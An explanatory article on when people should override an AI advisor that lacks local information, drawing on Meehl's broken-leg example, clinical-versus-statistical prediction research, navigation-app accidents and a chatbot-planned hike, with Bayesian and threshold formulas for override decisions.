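# When humans should override an AI advisor that may lack local information

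## AI advisors and the facts they cannot see

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer or action to a person, who makes the final decision. Advisors range from short statistical formulas, such as those that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after parole, to large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Many make fewer mistakes than the people they advise, so always deferring to one would often work well. But an advisor works only from the data it receives, and the person on the spot may know a fact that is missing from those data. In the early 1950s, psychologists were already arguing over what to do in that situation.

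A bakery, for example, uses software that recommends how many loaves to bake. The software has three years of sales data, the calendar and the weather forecast, and over a year its estimates were more accurate than the manager's. It recommends 120 loaves for Friday. On Thursday evening a customer mentions that the office block across the road, which buys about a third of the bread, will be closed the next day because of a burst pipe, so the manager bakes 80.

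In this example, the software is the advisor and the manager is the judge, psychologists' term for anyone who receives advice and makes the final decision. What the customer said is local information, which means anything with predictive value that the judge has and the advisor does not take into account. Many papers call it private information. Baking 80 loaves is an override, a final decision that departs from the recommendation wholly or in part, so baking 110 would also count. People tend to overlook the requirement that local information have predictive value. A manager's feeling that Friday will be slow is also something the software lacks, but it is a reason to bake less only if such feelings have gone with slow Fridays in the past.

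### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared how well clinicians and formulas predict what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the example. An actuarial table, which turns past frequencies into forecasts, gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, but the table still gives 90 percent because it doesn't include injuries. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare, decisive fact about one case that a statistical rule does not contain.

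The example is a concession in a book that mostly favours statistical prediction. Meehl compared clinicians and formulas on questions with a short list of possible outcomes, requiring that both have the same data, and the formula seldom lost. Recht reports two later reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas were ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6 percent. Of the 48 predictions in Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 52 percent favoured the statistical method and 10 percent the clinician.

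Recht argues that this is close to arithmetic. Among people with identical data, some share q will go on to reoffend, or to see a film. A forecaster who has only those data must give everyone in the group the same probability p. If each forecast is scored by the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 or 0), the group's average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. So a clinician with the same data can match a forecast of q but cannot, on average, beat it. The table's one real weakness on these terms is that it relies on the future resembling the past.

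The argument doesn't apply to a broken leg because a broken leg splits a group that the table treats as one. If the table is based on 1,000 Fridays and Glotz had a broken leg on two of them, excluding those two raises the rate from 90 percent to 90.2 percent. The table is still as good as ever for the other 998 Fridays, but it is useless for those two, and nobody can tell from its average accuracy which two they are.

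Meehl did not think this entitled clinicians to depart from the table whenever a case struck them as special. In the last paragraph of the book, he replies to a clinician who protests that a case is special, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". He looks instead at how often the clinician has been right when making that protest, and advises ignoring the clinician if that is less often than the table. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in the journal *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

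The evidence for this was suggestive but thin. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of fourteen counselors who forecast the first-year grades of 543 students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Counselors who saw the formula's forecast before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the formula, a result on the border of statistical significance, though the weakest counselors did gain from seeing it. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a later experiment in which people picked winners of baseball's most valuable player award. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that in a given period the award had gone to the candidate from the higher-placed team 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball picked fewer winners than people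 who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers that the rule, applied blindly, would have given them. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

A story in the same chapter suggests one reason why extra knowledge of a case can do harm, or at best nothing. Dawes had worked out that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom a psychology admissions committee at Oregon went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. The next year Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants above the line, but secretly included any below it who had a particular strength that the scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them high enough to have a chance. For each such applicant there was another above the line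 with a comparable strength. The episode shows how a fact can be true, favourable and absent from the formula and still change nothing. A newly broken leg does change the prediction, because hardly anyone with one goes to the movies. The measure in the Oregon episode was the committee's own ratings, so it cannot show that the cut-off picked better students.

Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes the general habit of overruling machines too often as "seeing broken legs everywhere". Its example is freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers during the game. The best human partners overruled the machine only a handful of times per game, and some grandmasters failed because their confidence led them to interfere more.

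### Why the advisor lacks the fact

To use local information, a judge must first realise that the advisor does not have it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) notes that decision-makers often do not understand what information a model has compared with themselves. The paper uses "unobservables" for features that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Knowing the four ways a fact can go missing helps a judge notice the gap, and an emergency control room in Wales illustrates three of them.

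In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed a dispatch team of one clinician and one allocator. The team monitors a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends specialist critical care crews to about 15 of them. The researchers wanted to find out where an algorithm could help with this work before anyone built one.

Control room staff use some information that nobody enters into a database. A critical care crew may begin its shift with an equipment problem, which the staff remember or note on paper. They keep track of where each crew is and when it will probably be free in the same way. An advisor with access to every database in the building could therefore still recommend sending the crew with the faulty equipment.

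Other facts change after someone has collected them. Each hospital's capacity varies daily and sometimes hourly, so the staff ask about it at the start of a shift and keep asking for the next twelve hours. Written lists of what an ambulance crew carries often don't match what it has. Rules can also become outdated. Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay fixed for decades although they stop working well within years, because the population they describe has changed.

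Users may also leave out important facts. Someone reporting a road accident may not think to say how far from the van the cyclist landed, or that the windscreen has cracked, and the clinician finds out by asking. On a call about a choking child, a clinician who hears a baby crying in the background asks whether that baby is the patient, because a child who can cry can breathe. Similarly, if a user describes a headache to a chatbot but leaves out the tablets they took for it, the case the chatbot receives differs from the real one.

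Finally, a fact may be on file and up to date, but the system may not use it. For example, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists could be given contextual information that was not available to the AI. This information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

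Who can supply a missing fact depends on why the AI lacks it. A user can type in what they left out, a hospital can update an old figure, and a developer can add an input to a model. Facts that nobody has recorded are harder to supply. Wilson and colleagues concluded that entering every change into a machine would be too burdensome for the control room and would distract staff from clinical decisions.

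### Missing facts and poor reasoning

An advisor can also have the relevant fact and use it badly. Suppose Friday is a public holiday, the holiday is in the bakery software's calendar, and the software still forecasts an ordinary Friday. The manager may be right to override here too, but now both sides have the same data and disagree about what to conclude from it. Meehl's book compares human judgment with statistical prediction in this situation, and people mostly do worse. Even where people do better, the next version of the software may handle holidays properly.

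But however well a system reasons, it cannot use three years of sales data to work out what was said about the burst pipe on Thursday evening. So if the advisor reasons better than the judge, only a missing fact gives the judge a lasting reason to override it. Research on human–AI teams calls these two differences information asymmetry, where one party has facts that the other lacks, and capability asymmetry, where one party is better at using the facts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a model that rests on both.

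Researchers have often confused having more information with reasoning better. Dawes and colleagues knew of a few medical studies in which doctors beat the formula, but the doctors in those studies had more information. In one, a critical care physician predicted better than a standard scoring system called APACHE-II, but the physician had seen the patient, taken a history and carried out an examination. This result doesn't show that the physician reasons better, since the formula might have won if it had included the same observations. They add in a footnote that a new version, APACHE-III, had since proved superior to such judgment at predicting which intensive care patients would survive to leave hospital. They do not say whether new inputs or better weights made the difference. Either way, a fact the advisor lacks is a reason to override it only for as long as the advisor lacks it.

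AI advisors lack local information less often than they once did. Meehl in 1954 was thinking of formulas with a few numbers in them, and Recht observes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. An advisor that accepts ordinary prose can take in almost anything people tell it, so there are fewer facts it could not use. But it still lacks facts that nobody has told it, such as an unreported equipment problem.

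### Two opposite errors

A judge can go wrong by following advice that local facts show to be wrong. For example, the manager hears about the burst pipe, bakes 120 loaves anyway and throws out a third. One cause is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of checking other available evidence. The opposite error is to reject good advice on a hunch, as when the manager bakes 80 loaves because Friday feels slow, then runs out by eleven.

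*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the choice between accepting and rejecting advice as a problem in signal detection, a branch of statistics that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. A person judging advice has some ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, and also a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Changing only the tendency reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, a manager who becomes more sceptical of an AI's advice to order extra bread wastes less bread but runs out more often. Local information can reduce both kinds of error by helping the manager tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

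Overriding an AI advisor can lose many more correct answers than it gains. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, the advisor is right in 90 and the judge, working alone, is right in 70. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 34 cases, and the judge will be right in 7 of these and the advisor in 27. A judge who overrides at every disagreement ends up with 70 correct answers, and one who tosses a coin each time can expect 80. But a judge who overrides only five times, based on definite local facts, and is right in four of the five ends up with 93.

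That last result is an instance of complementarity, in which a person and an advisor together do better than either alone. Complementarity describes a series of decisions, and one can establish it only after the outcomes are known. On Thursday evening, the manager does not yet know Friday's outcome.

Some designs try to take part of the choice away from the judge by having the advisor abstain, either by declining to recommend or by handing the case to a person. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) include an algorithm that sometimes gives no recommendation in their study of a simulated hiring task. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) find that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. This works when the system's confidence falls in the cases it gets wrong. In Professor Glotz's case it would not fall, because the table has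 no entry for legs and still forecasts 90 percent for Friday.

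## Accidents in which people followed navigation apps and chatbots

People have followed navigation apps into swamps, onto railway lines and off broken bridges. Drivers should be well placed to correct an app when its map is out of date, because they can see the road. Some of these drivers ignored things that were plain to see. Others had no visible sign of danger, or none that a stranger to the area would have understood, so being there gave them no local information.

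### 158 incidents in the news

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of these accidents in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. They contacted several police forces and national safety agencies in the United States and Germany and found that nobody kept a record of such accidents. So they collected news reports, a method public health researchers use to count events that no agency tracks, such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars. They searched a news database for stories published in English since 2010, refining their keywords until about 41 percent of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all, removed opinion columns and second reports of the same event, and were left with 158 incidents.

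Two coders, each with master's degrees in both geography and computer science, then classified the stories. They recorded what had happened, how serious it was, what had gone wrong with the technology and whether the driver was local. To check that they applied the categories consistently, both coded the same 40 articles. Their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.95 on every question, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a story had too little information to answer a question, they left the answer blank.

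Fifty-two people died in these incidents, two of them children. The paper's table lists 44 fatal incidents, though its text also gives 45. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. More than half caused neither death nor serious injury. In one of these, skiers bound for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in a town called Plagne 715 km away. Crashes made up 57 percent of the incidents, strandings 20 percent and long detours 16 percent. In the rest, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed. Over half the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15 percent in a representative sample of American crashes, and drivers often hit a wall, a guardrail or a low bridge. This suggests that many of their vehicles were too wide or too tall for the road.

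The coders could identify a technical cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, or 53 percent, a fact about a road was missing or wrong, such as its width, its surface or the height of the bridges over it. The road itself was missing or wrong in only five. So the map usually showed correctly that there was a road, but the app did not take into account that it was a dirt track, or that a lorry would not fit under the bridge. Drivers can often supply these facts, because they can see that the surface has turned to dirt, or know the height of their lorry. Temporary blockages caused just three incidents.

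The driver was distracted in 21 of the deadly incidents, so not all of the 52 deaths resulted from bad advice. One driver killed a cyclist while using the device's zoom function, and the route on the screen may have been good.

The coders could not tell from the stories whether the driver was local in 37 percent of the incidents. In the rest, 78 percent of the drivers were not local. This figure cannot establish that unfamiliar roads put non-local drivers at greater risk, because those drivers also use navigation more. If they made 78 percent of all the trips for which people use an app, their risk per trip would be no greater than that of locals. Lin and colleagues accept that people probably use navigation more away from home, but still describe non-local drivers as being at substantially greater risk.

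News reports have other biases. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a dented bumper, which probably inflates the share of fatal incidents. But if someone dies alone on a remote road, nobody may learn that an app was involved. Lin and colleagues note that these two biases could offset each other, but no one knows how large either is. The stories also came almost entirely (97 percent) from five English-speaking countries.

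The study can't be used to calculate the number of accidents per trip, because it includes an unknown fraction of the accidents and no count of trips. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reports about 50 million searches a day on Google Maps in India alone. With that many searches, even a very reliable app would sometimes lead people into danger.

The collection also leaves out drivers who ignored a correct instruction and got lost, and drivers who followed one and got home, because neither makes the news. Lin and colleagues think these devices have probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help. The incidents can still show how following the advice went wrong and what the person could have noticed beforehand.

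### Contradictions in plain view

Some drivers could see that the advice was wrong. Lin and colleagues mention a tourist who drove a rental car across a beach and into the Atlantic, and a driver in Belgium who set off for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia. Observers asked how the second driver could have missed the road signs in several languages. Another driver went 48 km on the wrong side of a highway after taking the wrong ramp.

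A woman who drove into a swamp while following a navigation app explained, "I don't know the area at all", and said that she had therefore assumed the road was fine. She seems to have trusted the app about everything there, including what was in front of her car. Not knowing the area was a good reason to trust the app about which road led where, but not about whether the ground was solid. Drivers can recognise the sea, for example, without knowing the area.

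These accidents look like automation bias, though news stories make the mistakes seem more obvious than they were. Readers know from the headline that the car is going into the swamp, while the driver may have seen a wet track much like the last one. Still, a driver does not have to be sure the app is wrong before stopping to look, because that takes only a minute or two.

### Signs that need interpreting

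Other people saw something unusual that was consistent with good advice. A dirt road is a typical example, because most dirt roads lead somewhere. A British couple and their children spent four days stuck on an unsealed road in Australia after torrential rain turned it to mud. According to Lin and colleagues, they thought the satnav was offering them a significant shortcut. People who assume that an advisor knows the area can take an odd-looking road as proof of its local knowledge.

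Neither the road surface nor the rain was alarming alone, but together they gave the family good reason to turn back. In the 158 incidents, strandings were more frequent than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather, especially where both occurred. A Canadian couple in Nevada had less evidence of danger when they chose the "shortest path" option on their device, since the name doesn't indicate that the road may be dangerous. It took them down a little-maintained road, where they were stranded for 49 days and the husband died.

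A sign can also become clearer with time. One driver was approaching a freeway ramp at night, right beside a railway track, when his device instructed him to turn right, and he turned onto the track. Anyone might have made that mistake in the dark, but he continued for ten kilometres, until a train destroyed the car. He survived only by jumping out. Lin and colleagues blame an ambiguous instruction for his wrong turn. In three other incidents in which someone drove along a railway track beside a road, they think the display probably helped to mislead the driver. Navigation software corrects for small errors in satellite position by moving the car's marker to the nearest road, so the screen would have shown the car on the correct road while it was on the track.

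Mountain rescuers now see similar problems with chatbots. Around the start of September 2026, three inexperienced hikers used Google's chatbot Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta, in California. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* reports that they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon, and began the descent near dark. One of the hikers fell and injured a knee, and they spent the night in a canyon. Rangers and volunteers found them exhausted, hungry and thirsty the next morning.

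The sheriff's office called the hikers' reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep" because it had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, said that the chatbot's information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had shown poor mountain sense. The two accounts are compatible, since the supplies might have been enough for the eight-hour ascent the hikers had planned, but not for a day and a night. The public accounts do not include what the hikers typed, so it is unclear whether Gemini lacked facts about the group or used them badly.

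Gemini could not have predicted how slowly the three would climb, but they could work out their pace from a watch and the distance left. By early afternoon they had strong evidence that the plan had failed, though they may not have known what it meant. At 12:30, a hiker who hasn't heard of the noon rule may realize only that they are late, and not that it is time to go down. The time of day was valuable local information, but to use it the hikers needed general knowledge that a ranger could have given them before they set out.

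Meyers had dealt with two other incidents involving AI that year, the first year he had seen any. One visitor carried a very poor AI-generated map, and another was camping in a prohibited area because she said ChatGPT had told her she could. Neither visitor could have discovered the error just by looking around, unless there was a sign at the campsite. Both could have checked with the ranger station, one of the places Meyers advises people to get their information.

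### Nothing to see until too late

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in the dark and rain from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. He fell about 20 feet into a creek and drowned. Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge and because of Google*, reports that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs.

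Paxson's widow alleged in a lawsuit filed in September 2023 that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge. She also alleged that the road had no lighting and that Paxson had never been to the house where the party was held. He lived about four miles from the house. Although many studies would count him as a local driver, he knew no more about this bridge than a tourist would have.

If these allegations are correct, it is hard to say what should have made Paxson override the app. He had no reason to doubt the route, and he probably saw the gap too late to stop. He could have driven slowly enough to stop within the reach of his headlights, but he could not have known that this road required it, so he would have had to drive that way on every unlit road. Whether he should have acted differently may matter in court. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023) notes that North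 Carolina recognises contributory negligence, a defence based on the victim's own carelessness.

WCNC Charlotte (2023) compared screenshots from MapQuest, which showed a break in the road at the creek, and Google Maps, which did not. If MapQuest's map was already correct on the night of the accident, comparing the two apps might have given Paxson a reason to stop. But few people compare maps for a ten-minute drive home, and nothing suggested to him that this drive needed it.

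In a similar accident in November 2024, three men died when their car went off an unfinished bridge over the Ramganga river near Bareilly, in northern India. Police believe Google Maps led them there. A police officer says in The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead* that floods had brought down part of the bridge earlier that year. According to the BBC, local people knew this and avoided the bridge, but the three men came from elsewhere.

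The reports give different times for the accident, which affects how much the driver could have seen. The Tribune puts it at about 10 a.m. on Sunday. The Express Tribune's *Three killed after Google Maps guides car off unfinished bridge in India* (2024) puts it at 2:30 p.m. on Saturday. Heren (2024), in *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off unfinished bridge'*, describes a foggy Saturday night. The reports also differ on whether the men were going to a wedding or returning from one. In clear daylight, an attentive driver might have noticed that the road ended, though perhaps not in time. At night in fog, the driver would have been in much the same position as Paxson.

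Reports also differ on what stood at the entrance. The BBC reports that there were no barricades or signs. OHeraldo's *UP Police Book Engineers, Google Maps Official After Car Falls Off Under-Construction Bridge* mentions a thin wall that had once blocked the way but was broken by the time of the accident. An intact wall would have shown any driver, with or without an app, that the bridge was closed.

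Police opened a case against four engineers from the state's road department. The day after the accident, Rediff (2024) reported that a regional Google official was under investigation but not yet named in the case. Two days later, ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) listed the regional manager of Google Maps among the accused and said the investigation report had gone to the government. Google said it was cooperating.

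The road department put up a wall, barricades and signs soon after the deaths, but the bridge was still unrepaired in October 2026. Jagran's *3 मौतों के बाद भी 5 बार अटकी फाइल!* (2026) reports that objections from a finance committee were holding up the 1.4 billion rupees needed for the repair. That month, a car whose occupants were following Google Maps fell into the Ganges at Unnao, in the same state. Jagran later reported that one man had swum to safety but the driver was still missing after 22 hours.

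Advice to trust one's own eyes is useless when a driver can't see the danger until it is too late. Only a barrier on the road or a correction to the map could have warned Paxson in time. Hickory residents put concrete barricades on both sides of the gap after he died. Nobody had taken responsibility for the bridge for years before that. It stood on a private road, so the county and the state said they had no authority to fix it, and the original developer's company had dissolved.

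### Residents who reported the danger

In both Hickory and Bareilly, people living nearby had local information that the driver lacked. They were not in the car, so they could not override the advice, but they could report the error to try to get it corrected for later drivers.

In September 2020, two years before the accident, a Hickory resident used Google Maps' feature for suggesting edits to report that the bridge had washed away. The resident asked Google to "make this road reflect that", according to WCNC Charlotte. The resident wrote again in November, and Google replied by email that it had received the report and was reviewing it. Paxson's family alleges that other people had also sent reports and that Google took no further action on any of them. It also alleges that the app was still sending drivers over the bridge in April 2023, six months after the death. In September 2023, Google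 expressed its sympathy to the family and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

Ashish Nair, who used to work for Google Maps and later founded another mapping company, told the BBC that Google Maps receives millions of such reports, more than its staff can handle. He said it prioritizes complaints about busy roads and those from the authorities. Someone then compares the report with satellite images, street-level photographs and government notices before changing the map.

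This order of priority makes sense if the aim is to help as many drivers as possible, but it is a poor way to find a bridge like the one in Hickory. That bridge was on a private road through a housing development. Such roads carry little traffic, and no authority was responsible for reporting on this one, so a report about it would probably rank low on both counts, however serious the danger. Google cannot simply accept every report, because mistaken or malicious ones would close good roads. But wrongly closing a small bridge sends a few drivers on a detour, while wrongly keeping it open can kill someone. Google should therefore check a report that a bridge is gone more quickly than a report that a café has moved, even if fewer people use the bridge.

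An app's operator can also detect a road closure that nobody has reported, because it receives position signals from users' phones. The family's lawyers argue that Google should have noticed that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. A lack of traffic is stronger evidence of a closure if the road used to be busy. Suppose that, while the bridge was open, one app user a week crossed it on average, at random times. The chance of seeing nobody in a particular week would be e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so one empty week would be weak evidence of a closure. The chance of seeing nobody for half a year would be e⁻²⁶, about one in 200 billion. Even on a road that quiet, some months without drivers would be good evidence, and the bridge in Hickory had been down for nine years.

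Map errors can be corrected quickly once someone makes them a priority. ETV Bharat reports that Google removed the route over the Bareilly bridge four days after the accident. Reports from users may also affect legal responsibility. Saima Khan, an Indian lawyer, told the BBC that the country's law protects platforms that only pass on information from others, but that a company might be liable for negligence if it received correct information in time and didn't act on it.

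### Design proposals from 2017

Lin and colleagues suggested several changes to navigation apps but did not test them. Some would give the apps information they lacked. Mapping companies would not add a road until they knew at least its surface type and overhead clearance. The app would also consider the user's vehicle and recent weather, so that it would not, for instance, send an ordinary car down a dirt road after 20 centimetres of rain in a day. The family in Australia might not have had to work out what the mud meant if they had used such an app.

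A separate navigation mode for people driving outside their home region would, where possible, keep them on main roads and away from complicated junctions. It would also switch off extras, such as the restaurant search, while the car was moving. This would reduce distraction, which played a part in nearly half the deadly incidents, and may be worth doing even if visitors are no more at risk than locals.

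Another proposal is for the app to prompt drivers to check their surroundings at particular moments. If the car's satellite position kept differing slightly from the road on the map, the app would report the mismatch and prompt the driver to confirm that the car was on a legal road. A driver on a railway track could answer immediately. The prompt would probably not have appeared in Hickory, because Paxson was on the road where the app placed him until that road ended.

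Many devices tell users to pay attention to their surroundings, but they do it when the user switches them on. Lin and colleagues say that such blanket warnings are known to be ineffective, but their evidence is slight because they cite a guide to writing error messages, not a trial with drivers. Still, there is good reason to expect little from these warnings, since the message is the same before a safe trip and a dangerous one and doesn't help the driver tell them apart. The terms of service have the same problem. Nair points out that they require users to apply their own judgement on the road, but a driver on an unlit road in the rain can do so conscientiously and still have no way of knowing that the next bridge is missing.

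## How to calculate when an override is justified

A driver who sees mud on a recommended road has some evidence against the route, but mud is common and most muddy roads are passable. The driver can decide whether to turn back with a short calculation that combines how often the app is wrong, how strongly mud indicates danger, and how much worse a crash would be than a detour.

### Yes-or-no choices

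The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It starts with the odds that the advice is wrong, leaving the local cue aside. A 10 percent chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the cue's likelihood ratio gives the odds that the advice is wrong, given the cue. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears when the advice is wrong divided by how often it appears when the advice is right.

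The last step is to compare the risk with the costs. Weather forecasters have a simple way of doing this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone facing possible ice on a road can pay C for protection, or do nothing and lose L if the ice comes. If P is the chance of ice, doing nothing costs P × L on average, so protection is worth buying when P is greater than C/L. For a person with an AI advisor, C is the cost of overriding and L is the loss an override avoids if the advice is wrong.

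Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the roads an app recommends is impassable, that anyone who continues along an impassable road will crash, and that a detour is 1/10,000 as bad as a crash. A driver should then override the app if the chance that the road is impassable is greater than 1 in 10,000. A driver with no local information faces a tenth of that risk and should continue. A very small number of these drivers will crash, as Philip Paxson did in Hickory, but a crash does not show that the driver made a bad decision.

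Suppose the driver sees fresh mud with no tyre tracks in it, which is 20 times more likely if the road is impassable than if it is passable. The odds that the road is impassable rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 20 in 100,000, or 2 in 10,000. That is twice the threshold, so the driver should stop and check, or turn back if checking is impossible, even though the road is almost certainly passable.

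Of 100,000 drivers who see such mud, about 20 are heading for an impassable road. If all 100,000 go on, the resulting crashes are as bad as 200,000 detours. If they all turn back, they make 100,000 detours, which is half as bad, even though 99,980 of them didn't need to turn back.

These drivers would fail the test Meehl proposed for clinicians, which was to count how often they are right when they object that a case is special. Counting works when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Doctors use a more general rule that also works when one mistake is worse than the other. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula. A doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B and H are equal, the threshold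 is 50 percent, so overriding an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time requires a cue with a likelihood ratio above 9. Professor Glotz's broken leg easily exceeds that. A hunch with no predictive value has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

People often find it hard to say how many times worse one mistake is than another, but they can work it out from a choice they would make. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. The odds at 20 percent are 1 to 4, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

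The loss has to be an average over all the possible outcomes if the advice is wrong. If nine drivers in ten notice an impassable road in time and lose little by turning round, the average loss is about a tenth of a crash. The threshold then rises to about 1 in 1,000, so the driver who sees the mud should go on after all. Lowering the probability as well would wrongly count these nine drivers twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in medicine, when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent.

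A judge may also have private reasons for preferring one choice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever confidence in their own answer is below a cutoff. If the worker expects a penalty for relying on AI, the cutoff falls and they keep more of their own answers. This is sensible for the worker, given the penalty, but it makes the work less accurate.

### Numerical estimates

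The bakery manager has to choose a number of loaves, so the question is how far to move from the software's figure. Having estimated the effect of the local fact, the manager should usually adjust by somewhat less than the estimate. Large estimates tend to be large partly because of error, and the true effect is on average closer to zero. The best adjustment is the estimate multiplied by

k = var(effect) / (var(effect) + var(error)).

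Here var(effect) is the variance of the true effects of such facts from one occasion to another, and var(error) is the variance of the manager's errors in estimating them. k is close to 1 when the estimates are nearly perfect and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. The formula comes from weighting each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

For example, suppose the true effects of local news on the bakery's sales have a standard deviation of 30 loaves, or a variance of 900. The manager estimates that closing the office block will cut sales by 40. If this figure comes from the office's regular orders, its error might have a standard deviation of 5 loaves, or a variance of 25. Then k is 900/925, or 0.97, and the manager should take 39 loaves off the recommended 120 and bake 81. If the 40 is a guess whose error also has a standard deviation of 30 loaves,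 k is 0.5 and the manager should take off 20 loaves and bake 100.

Shrinking the estimate towards zero assumes that local news raises sales about as often as it lowers them. If news of a certain kind nearly always lowers sales, the manager should shrink the estimate towards its usual effect instead. The formula also gives the best forecast, but that may not be the best number to bake if running out is much worse than throwing bread away.

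A judge may have a complete estimate of their own to combine with the advisor's. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) gives the best weights when the two estimates are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low. If the judge's errors have a variance of 3 and the advisor's a variance of 1, the best weight of advice is 75 percent. The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the advisor's alone.

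To use these weights, the judge must know how accurate each estimate is. If the judge in this example believes the two are equally accurate and takes a simple average, the error variance is 1, the same as if the judge had copied the advisor. A judge who gives their own estimate more weight than the advisor's would do worse than copying.

With either formula, the right weight varies from case to case with the judge's information. But people in a demand-forecasting experiment, described later, used much the same weight across cases.

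### Only what the cue adds

The bakery software's recommendation already allows for the forecast rain, so a manager who takes off ten more loaves because rain is coming counts the rain twice. A likelihood ratio can count evidence twice in the same way. Dirt roads may be impassable far more often than paved ones, but if the app already accounts for road surface, the fact that a recommended road is dirt may be no further evidence against it. The ratio has to come from cases in which the advisor, with the information it has, gave this advice.

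*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much separate evidence can matter. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5 percent. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence, a second flag multiplies the odds by 70 again, raising the chance to 83.1 percent.

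But if the doctor and the AI are looking at the same shadow on the X-ray and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will believe it is 83.1 percent. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat the AI's advice as independent of one's own information when the two share evidence.

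Amin and colleagues explain how good advice can make a person's decisions worse. They define the marginal value of the AI's information as the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from adding it to what the person already knows. They then subtract a behavioural penalty, the loss caused by combining the two imperfectly. For squared error and some other common measures, the difference is exactly what the person gains from having the AI. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would have done better without the advice.

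In the model, the person and the AI each have some of a large number of small cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. Suppose the person's cues are together as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, the AI's are two-fifths as informative, and the overlap is 70 percent. The person's average squared error, on the model's scale, is 0.500 alone and could fall to 0.489 with ideal use of the AI, so the marginal value is 0.011. If the person ignores the overlap completely (complete correlation neglect), the error rises to 0.514, which is a penalty of 0.025 relative to ideal use. When the overlap is below half, even people who ignore it completely gain from the AI.

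Making an AI more capable does not necessarily increase the proportion of its cues that the person also has. If the AI picks up more cues at random from the same kinds of data, that proportion stays about the same. It changes when the AI gets access to something different, such as a new sensor.

The evidence that people make this mistake is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. The most successful of the 12 models that Agarwal's team tried on the radiologists' judgments assumed that the radiologists ignored the dependence between their own information and the AI's. It also suggested that they gave the AI's information too little weight.

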